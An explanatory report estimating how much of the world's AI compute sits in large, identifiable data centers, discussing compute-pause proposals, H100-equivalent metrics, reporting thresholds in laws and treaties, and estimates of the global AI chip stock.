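# Share of World AI Compute Held in Large Identifiable Data Centers

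## What is being measured, and why the share matters

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies, governments and researchers use to train and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialized chips, and most of those chips are in data centers, buildings that house, power and cool large numbers of computers. Data centers range in size from a few cabinets in a university basement to Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known one for AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Colossus 2 has room for 1,246 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. The share of world AI compute in large identifiable data centers is the part of the total located at big sites that someone could find, measure and tie to a responsible firm.

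Anyone who hopes to regulate AI through its hardware needs a rough idea of this share. It matters most to people who want to be able to switch off most of that hardware.

### The soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) a capability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare for superintelligent AI. He would support using it only if legal liability for the harm AI causes proved too weak. It would apply to industrial-scale hardware, not consumer devices. Governments could require owners to register their AI hardware and could verify its location. In a more advanced version, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into each industrial AI machine, and the machine would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major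 international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could secretly exempt an army or a favored company. Buterin stops at 90 to 99 percent because removing the last few percent would require kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. He calls the scheme a stopgap because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

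Buterin repeated the range in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* reports that he preferred building a "pause button" of 90 to 99 percent for later to slowing AI at once. He seems to have warmed to slowing down since. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported in November 2026 that he backed slowing the data center race. Later that month, his *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argued against a plan in which safety-minded labs race ahead now and pause among themselves at the brink. His alternative includes cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, and the soft pause would need both.

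A cut this deep leaves very little room for chips that nobody can find. If a fifth of the world's compute is in unknown places, switching off all the rest cuts the total by only 80 percent. Registration and location checks depend on finding the machines. Withholding the weekly signature would stop a chip with the lock wherever it is, but the lock would go only into new hardware, and millions of chips are already running without it. Buterin would also use random inspections to verify the scheme, which requires knowing where the chips are.

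### From chip to campus

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI work. Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A server is a computer that combines several accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. It can fill a whole cabinet, as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does with its 72 GPUs. Counts can go wrong because Nvidia sells these GPUs in pairs, called "superchips", so the same cabinet can be counted as 36 GB200s or 72 B200s. When industry sources mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 single GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

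A cluster is a group of servers with network links fast enough for them to share one job. A data center is the building that houses them, and a campus is several such buildings on neighboring land. Whether a campus counts as one data center or several is a matter of convention, but it affects the share held in large data centers, since eight 40 MW buildings could be eight small data centers or one large one. Epoch AI counts them as one if they are near each other, run hardware specialized for AI, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. "Near" has no hard limit, but the rule of thumb is less than 10 km, and the buildings don't need a network connection between them. From here on, "site" means a data center as Epoch AI defines it, whether it has one building or several.

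### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean anything. The usual remedy is to state computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, a GPU that was the industry's workhorse in 2023 and 2024. The H100-equivalent (H100e), as Epoch AI defines it, compares chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations they can perform each second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

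The divisor is the H100's speed without "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. The speed on Nvidia's data sheet is twice as high because it includes sparsity, which most AI work doesn't use. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit speed instead.

Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

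The unit has several weaknesses. It is based on the manufacturer's specified peak speed, which software rarely reaches in practice. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which suits training large models, but Epoch AI thinks a 4-bit format is more likely to be used when a finished model answers users, and some chips gain more than others from the switch. The formula also leaves out memory and networking. A chip generating text for a user often spends its time waiting for data from memory, so a chip with fast memory can be more useful than its H100e figure indicates.

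The H100e count leaves out networking, so a million H100e scattered over a thousand server rooms counts the same as a million on one campus, though only the campus could readily train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). If a pause is meant to stop training, the share in H100e probably understates how much of the relevant capacity the large sites hold. Scattered chips are a much better substitute for a campus when running existing models, so the share in H100e is closer to accurate for that use.

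### IT power and facility power

Outsiders can rarely count the chips in a data center, but they can often estimate its power in megawatts, so many compute figures are based on power estimates. But "the power of a data center" can mean at least three things.

At a site with 100 MW of IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, the accelerators account for only about 57 MW. The rest goes to other server components and networking equipment, which Epoch AI accounts for by multiplying chip power by 1.74, a factor from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by the site's peak "power usage effectiveness", which it sets by default at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The same site therefore has a facility power of 120 or 140 MW.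 Dividing a facility figure from a press release by the wattage of one chip gives more than twice the true number of chips.

These figures are all capacities. Actual consumption is lower because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance, and Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

Power is also an imperfect guide to compute, as Epoch AI's estimates for the five sites with the most IT power show. The last column is compute divided by power.

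| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. This is probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which offer less peak arithmetic per watt than recent Nvidia GPUs. Still, the difference is modest enough that 1,000 H100e per megawatt is a reasonable rule of thumb for new hardware. By that rule, a large site, defined as one with at least 100 MW of IT power, holds roughly 100,000 H100e or more.

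### Owner, operator and user

Often one company owns a chip, another runs the building that houses it, and a third uses it. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and a developer called Crusoe built the campus. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. This is the normal arrangement for both AI companies. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and they owned very little of that compute.

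Even companies with large data centers of their own rent compute from others, and some rent it to competitors. Meta, which owns a huge fleet, also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. Microsoft acquires capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. SpaceX built data centers for its own models and now rents part of the capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

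So it matters which firm a government writes to. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so an order to the leading AI labs would leave most of the world's AI chips running. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI chips to choose the ads and posts that people see. A site operator can cut the power but may know little about what is running. The chip owner has the purchase records and presumably knows where the chips went, which makes ownership the most practical basis for a count. Epoch AI counts by owner, which means it attributes a lab's rented compute to the cloud company that supplies it.

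Some of the compute that Epoch AI assigns to a technology company belongs partly to outside investors or to the data center's developer, often through a joint venture. Some data centers of xAI, now part of SpaceX, are owned this way, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will be too. Epoch AI therefore advises against reading its figures as anyone's assets. For a pause, who legally owns a data center matters less than who can order it to shut down, but a government would want to settle who has that authority before an emergency.

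Discussions of who owns AI compute often use three terms. Hyperscalers are the five largest US data center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (some writers leave Oracle out). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips. Sovereign AI is computing capacity that strengthens a country's AI capability. It usually has government backing, though a company often owns the chips.

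### Large and identifiable are separate tests

Large data centers are not always identifiable, but a building that uses as much electricity as a city is often hard to hide. Modern AI data centers have cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby, all visible in satellite images. Diesel generators also normally need an air quality permit, and local governments in the US typically put these permits online.

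Yet researchers miss some large sites and find others by luck. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, and it discovered other Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying one of Meta's. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Permit rules vary within the US and even more abroad, so sites of the same size may have extensive public records in one place and none in another. Even when a site is easy to see, its user may be unknown.

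Small sites fail the test of size, but they can still be easy to identify. A satellite survey would not pick out a 2 MW university cluster, but the university has an invoice for every chip, and a registration rule like Buterin's would put the cluster on the list from the first day. Such sites matter because there are so many of them. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

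Whether a site is identifiable also depends on who is looking and for how long. Epoch AI works mostly from public evidence. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 large US sites, which held about 15 percent of the compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Ten months later, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. New construction explains some of the rise, and a wider search explains much of the rest. A government that could demand sales records, electricity contracts and customs declarations should identify more sites than a research group with satellite pictures.

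### The short answer

By early December 2026, Epoch AI had found and measured 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. These held about 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The share in large sites is somewhat smaller because a few of the 99 are below 100 MW. Ownership is more concentrated, with the five hyperscalers holding around 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Buterin's proposal needs to cover at least 90 percent. The publicly identified sites hold roughly half of that, and the five companies' records would add a good deal more. But shutting down everything those companies own would still fall short without the neoclouds, the Chinese firms and many smaller owners.

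## Choosing the size above which a data center counts as large

The share of AI compute in large data centers depends on the threshold for "large", and existing laws and proposals set very different ones. The European Union requires reports from data centers of 0.5 MW or more. A bill in the US Congress sets the threshold at 50 MW. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, sets it just above 16 H100s, which would fit in two servers. These thresholds also use different units, and the choice of unit matters almost as much as the number.

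### Power, compute or money

A rule can state its threshold in electrical power, computing capacity or money. Computing capacity can be expressed in operations per second or in H100e, which measure the same thing.

Compute matters to people worried about AI because it limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run, but companies often keep the type and number of their chips secret. Power is a cruder measure, but it is harder to hide, and the utility has its own meter readings. Power use can be estimated even at a site that generates its own electricity. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses them to check its power estimate.

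A threshold in dollars would suit a regulator who works from invoices or loan documents, but it is less useful to outsiders. Epoch AI publishes a cost for every site, but it calculates that cost from the site's power, assuming $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power regardless of the chips inside. On that assumption, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion.

### Same power, very different compute

The choice between measuring size by power and by compute matters because data centers use different chips. The sites below show how far the two measures can diverge. Colossus 1 is an older neighbor of Colossus 2, and the other three are in northern China. The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's current list, and the rest come from its pages on the other sites: *Colossus 1*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

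| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

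Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times as much compute. Colossus 2 has about six times as much compute per megawatt as Zhangbei.

Part of the gap comes from the age of the chips, as Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio shows. According to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, SAT14 at first had about 13,000 H100s on 19 MW, or roughly 680 H100e per megawatt. In March 2026, Microsoft added 12,750 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which needed 28 MW and provided about 32,000 H100e, or 1,150 per megawatt.

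Export controls explain much of the rest. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, slowing its arithmetic to stay within US limits on computing speed. Zhangbei has an estimated 213,000 H20s, each worth only about 0.15 H100e. It takes 17 H20s to match the peak speed of one B300, and together they use about six times as much power. The H20's memory is faster than an H100's, however, so Zhangbei is probably better at answering users than its H100e figure implies. Huawei designs its own chips, but US controls keep it from using the most advanced chip factories, and its Ascends also do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's best chips.

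Newer chips don't always raise the number of H100e per megawatt. A building with Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950 chips should open at the Horinger campus in early 2028. Epoch AI projects that the campus will then have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW, or only about 400 per megawatt.

These ratios are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power first and then infers the chips, so a wrong guess about the chips makes the compute figure wrong too. Around June 2026, Epoch AI's data on the largest sites still listed Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI's page for the site, updated in July, lists 32,000 for the same six buildings. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI revised its estimate of which chips the buildings contain.

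Whether a site counts as large can depend on the unit used for the threshold. Horinger and Zhangbei are both large if the threshold is 100 MW, but neither is if it is 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Horinger to pass 100,000 H100e in late December 2026, when its next building opens.

### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the US government. *EO 14110* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second for machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. This threshold was provisional until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

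The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 50,500 H100e, or about 50 MW of new hardware, at an H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity. But the order didn't make clear which numerical precision to use, as DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which would raise the threshold to about 101,000 H100s. Using Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed, which includes sparsity, would lower it to about 25,000. Colossus 2 would exceed the middle figure of 50,500 many times over, while SAT14, which now has about 45,000 H100e, would fall just short.

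The EU's rule is still in force and sets a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which implements the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators to report every data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Four cabinets of current Nvidia hardware would reach that threshold. The rule doesn't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, so it also applies to a bank's computer center with no AI chips. Operators report the owner's name, the municipality, the installed power, and figures on energy, water and waste heat. National governments and the Commission can see each site's data but must keep it confidential, and the public gets only national and EU totals. A European government could therefore use the reports to list buildings to visit, but it would have to find out for itself which ones contain AI chips.

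MIRI's draft treaty has by far the lowest threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require every cluster of more than 16 H100e to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely reach the limit. The number follows from the treaty's limits on training, which would require approval for runs above 10²² operations and ban runs that reach 10²⁴. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. The threshold would apply to many universities and startups, and even to a single server with eight B200s (about 20 H100e).

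Several US bills of 2026 also concern data centers, though they deal more with construction, electricity and water than with chips. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act (text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) would halt the construction of AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size, and any site that has a peak load above 20 MW and meets a test of its electrical equipment. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Associated Press had judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Barragán and Rep. Don Beyer proposed in November that AI data centers above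 50 MW report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year.

The Data Center Oversight Act may be the most useful bill for tracing chips. It would require operators to tell the Energy Information Administration who owns each data center and how much energy and water it uses. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). The agency would publish the information, so outsiders could use it too.

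The table converts the thresholds at 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the rule of thumb for new hardware. The moratorium bill's 20 MW is peak load, which includes cooling, so it corresponds to 14 to 17 MW of IT power. The range for the Barragán bill covers both possible meanings of "50 MW".

| Rule or proposal | Stated threshold | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 | 50 MW |
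| Barragán and Beyer bill | 50 MW | 36,000–50,000 | 36–50 MW |
| Moratorium bill | 20 MW peak load | 14,000–17,000 | 14–17 MW |
| EU reporting duty | 500 kW installed IT power | 500 | 0.5 MW |
| MIRI draft treaty | more than 16 H100e | 16 | 16 kW |

### Why 100 megawatts, and what changes at 10

All of these thresholds are below the 100 MW used here to define a large site. The higher threshold suits a count that relies on public evidence, which is much better for very big sites. It also roughly matches what governments could find quickly. Scher and colleagues think that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of around 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

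The threshold is in megawatts because estimates of a site's power depend less on guesses about its chips than estimates of its compute do. When Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Zhangbei by three quarters, the site would have dropped off a list of those above 100,000 H100e, but it stays on a list of those above 100 MW. The drawback is that a few sites count as large despite having little compute. This hardly distorts the result, because the share is measured in H100e and Zhangbei adds only 32,000.

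Lowering the threshold to 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e of new hardware, would bring in sites that cost a few hundred million dollars. Five examples in Epoch AI's data are xAI's site in Atlanta (17 MW), CoreWeave's in Dalton, Georgia (28 MW), the Southgate site in Melbourne (41 MW), CoreWeave's in Norway (42 MW) and SAT14 (47 MW). Together they have about 186,000 H100e, an eighth of Colossus 2's total. Researchers would have to find, measure and keep checking 40 such sites to account for as much compute as that one campus has. That is probably a waste of effort for a study of the frontier of AI training, but it is worthwhile for a 90 percent cut.

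A government can use more than one threshold. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could give owners of more than 100,000 H100e ten days to declare and centralize their chips, and owners of more than 10,000 another 30 days. Staggering the deadlines would give inspectors time to build up their search, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

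### One firm, several buildings

The simplest way to stay under a threshold is to divide the chips among several buildings. Executive Order 14110 was vulnerable to this because it applied to machines "in a single datacenter" without defining the term. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the three operating buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus have about 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100e. The campus as a whole is well over the order's threshold of 50,500, but no single building is. If the campus were in the United States and each building counted as a data center, the order would not have required Huawei to report it.

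Horinger also has a zone whose cooling looks too weak for AI, and Epoch AI leaves it out. A rule that counted the power of the whole campus would include those buildings.

To prevent splitting, the moratorium bill adds together adjacent or connected sites under common control. Epoch AI does much the same, using 10 km as a rule of thumb. A firm could still avoid either rule by putting its buildings farther apart and linking them by fiber. Scher and colleagues go further and would ban owners from breaking up a cluster, or rotating chips among sites, to escape monitoring. Inspectors could enforce that ban only if they had a record of who owned the chips to begin with.

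The EU regulation requires a separate report for each data center on a campus. This matters less there because the threshold is so low that the owner of a 100 MW campus would have to divide it into more than 200 data centers to keep it out of the reports.

### Several firms, one building

In other cases, several firms each use a small part of a large building. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* describes a cluster of 12,448 Nvidia GPUs, with 17 MW of IT power, inside a building that xAI shares with other tenants. The cooling equipment serves all the tenants, so satellite images, the usual physical evidence, can't show how much of it is for xAI. The chip count is public only because X Corp, the social media company, sought a county development authority's approval for $700 million of equipment.

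If a power threshold applies to the whole building, a site full of ordinary servers could count as a large AI data center because one tenant has some GPUs. If it applies to each tenant, a building full of AI chips could go uncounted because no single tenant reaches the threshold. For example, ten tenants the size of xAI's cluster would have a combined 170 MW, as much as Horinger, but each would be far below 100 MW.

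The EU makes the building's operator report, which at least gets the total right. But an operator that rents space to other firms can collect their figures through an anonymous internal system. The authorities might then know a building's exact power but not whose chips are using it. The operator's name may be enough for a pause, but a government would also need the tenants' names to trace chips that have moved elsewhere.

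### Better chips and growing sites

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as chips improve. When Biden signed his order, 50,500 H100e meant 50,500 actual H100s, which would use about 74 MW at SAT14's rate. The same capacity now takes about 20,000 B300s and 44 MW. Similarly, seven B200s are now enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100s.

As chips become more efficient, a fixed compute threshold covers physically smaller sites each year, so more owners have to report. A fixed power threshold exempts sites with increasing amounts of compute. A 99 MW site, just too small to count as large, would have about 68,000 H100e if it used H100s and about 114,000 if it used B300s. A regulator worried about both problems could require a report from any site that exceeds either a power or a compute threshold.

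The largest data centers have grown even faster than chips have improved. In August 2024 the largest known site had about 80,000 H100e, and the executive order's threshold was more than 60 percent of that. Epoch AI finds that the largest known site's compute has since doubled every seven months, and the threshold is now about 3 percent of Colossus 2's compute. The order required the Commerce Department to update its definitions regularly. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Any member of the council, which includes the United States and China, could veto the change.

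Annual reports can fail to show rapid growth even when the threshold is right. Under the EU regulation, an operator whose installed power changes during the year reports a weighted average, and the report is due the following May. Horinger began 2026 with 42 MW, and Epoch AI expects it to end the year with 216 MW. If it were in Europe and counted as one data center, its operator would report about 103 MW for 2026.

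## Estimating the world's total stock of AI chips

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, and most chip companies don't publish how many they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates sales from company accounts, price reports and occasional disclosures. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Beijing company Cambricon. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were probably running. The operating stock has since more than doubled, to around 36 million H100e in early December 2026, but that figure is an extrapolation and could easily be off by a quarter.

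### From revenue to chips

Nvidia matters most because it supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It reports its revenue every quarter, so the calculation for each model of chip is:

H100e sold = hardware revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

The revenue comes from Nvidia's data center division, which doesn't sell gaming GPUs. Nvidia splits this revenue into "compute" and "networking", and Epoch AI drops the networking part, which comes from sales of products such as cables and switches. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division took in $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion for compute. Epoch AI then subtracts another 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.

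Nvidia doesn't consistently report revenue by model, so the second step relies on its remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia said its Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) brought in nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the quarter ending April 2025.

The price is harder to estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for these chips, and the largest customers pay less than others. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of the revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI therefore uses price ranges, such as $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2025 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300.

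In its January 2026 figures, for example, Epoch AI attributes about $39 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to AI chips, including $23.3 billion to the B300. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 B300s. A B300 can do 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they equal 1.37 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates the margin of error with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, does the calculation, and repeats this many times. For the B300 in that quarter, the middle 90 percent of the results run from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e.

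Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwells through October 2025, not counting China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the usual count would be 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million, so the model may be about 8 percent too low for Nvidia, unless many of the Blackwells were the weaker B100.

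### Designers that reveal less

Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centers, so until recently they had no market price. It buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and has TSMC manufacture them. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about $13 billion of that to custom AI processors and roughly $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price Google pays, Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Google probably pays $9,800 to $14,700 for it.

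AMD sells its AI GPUs on the open market, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the GPUs' share of AMD's data center revenue to between 25 and 40 percent. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of the number of Ascend 910C chips in 2025 range from about 300,000 to 653,000. Cambricon publishes unit sales, but it is a very small producer. The roughly 110,000 AI chips it sold in 2025 equal only about 29,000 H100e.

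Voronoi's *Ranked* republishes Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest chip designers in the fourth quarter of 2025. The estimates total about 4.5 million H100e.

| Designer | Shipped in Q4 2025 (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Reported revenue, checked against disclosed unit sales |
| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's revenue and the estimated cost of parts |
| AMD | 226,000 | Estimated share of data center revenue |
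| Amazon | 221,000 | One disclosed total, spread over two years |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Outside analysts |

### How wrong the estimates have been

For most of the 90 percent intervals in the database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, and each is within a factor of roughly 1.5 of the middle estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It thought about a million were at two large campuses it had studied, and it used analysts' reports to estimate how many were elsewhere. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction in March that removed about 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4 percent of the world total. The numbers of Amazon's older chips and new Trainium3 chips are still poorly known,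 and the February version of the model left out the Trainium3.

By contrast, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Google in January, after concluding that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their compute rose by 36 percent. The mix of chips matters this much because some provide far more compute per dollar than others. A billion dollars buys about 59,000 H100e of B300s, but about 226,000 H100e of TPUv6e chips at the price Google pays.

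Independent errors partly cancel when the estimates for each chip designer are added together, so the total should be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. But mistakes about Nvidia's prices don't cancel, because they affect two-thirds of the total in the same direction.

### From chips sold to chips operating

A pause would switch off chips that are running, and a chip that Nvidia sold last week probably isn't running yet. It may go first to a server manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro, then to a cloud company, which has to install and connect it. Nvidia can record the revenue before the cloud company receives the chip. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it took weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

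Unsold chips are less of a problem, because a count based on revenue leaves them out. Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so a count based on production would have overstated its sales by 9 percent.

The usual way to estimate the operating stock is to count all the chips sold up to some earlier date, since chips take time to start operating after they are sold. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of December 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 12 million by the end of June. The operating stock at the end of the year was therefore 16 million if chips take three months to start operating, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI uses the three-month lag as its reference case but isn't sure which lag is closer to the truth. Sales are growing so fast that the choice of lag affects the estimate more than most of the disagreements about prices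 do.

Using the same lag for all chips is also too simple. Amazon said that its 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", which probably means they were already in use. Lagging Amazon's total by another quarter would wrongly remove about 200,000 H100e, but that is only about 1 percent of the world stock.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out or been replaced. AI chips typically last three to six years, so some of the oldest must be gone. But Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e sold. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips, the stock in December 2026 would be only about 4 percent smaller.

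### The total in late 2026

Updating the total requires some extrapolation because Epoch AI's recent work on chip prices still treated its 2026 sales estimates as incomplete. The growth rate is the main uncertainty. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means it doubled about every seven months. By October, Epoch AI estimated slower growth for the period since 2024, at a factor of 2.5 a year, or a doubling every nine months.

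The older figure was higher partly because it included 2023, when the compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between generations of chips, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

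Designers shipped 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments then grew at 2.5 times a year, designers shipped about 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, 7.1 million in the second and 9 million in the third, bringing the total sold by the end of September 2026 to about 42 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in September, this growth would also bring the 16 million sold by September 2025 to about 42 million.

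Shipments can vary widely from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. That is consistent with a world total of 9 million H100e for the third quarter, which would give Google about the same share as at the end of 2025. At the same share, the second quarter's figure would imply a world total of less than 5 million for that quarter.

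Another estimate starts from the power capacity of individual data centers. The 99 sites that Epoch AI had measured by December 3 have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. They would hold 15.7 million H100e at 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the rule of thumb for new hardware, or 17.3 million at 1,100 per megawatt, the average for the five largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites cover 46 percent of the operating stock, which implies a total of 34 to 38 million H100e.

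| Method | Operating stock, December 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 16 million at the end of 2025, growing 3.3 times a year | 53 million |
| 16 million at the end of 2025, growing 2.5 times a year | 40 million |
| Extrapolated sales, one-quarter lag | 39 million |
| Extrapolated sales, two-quarter lag | 30 million |
| Measured sites divided by coverage | 34–38 million |

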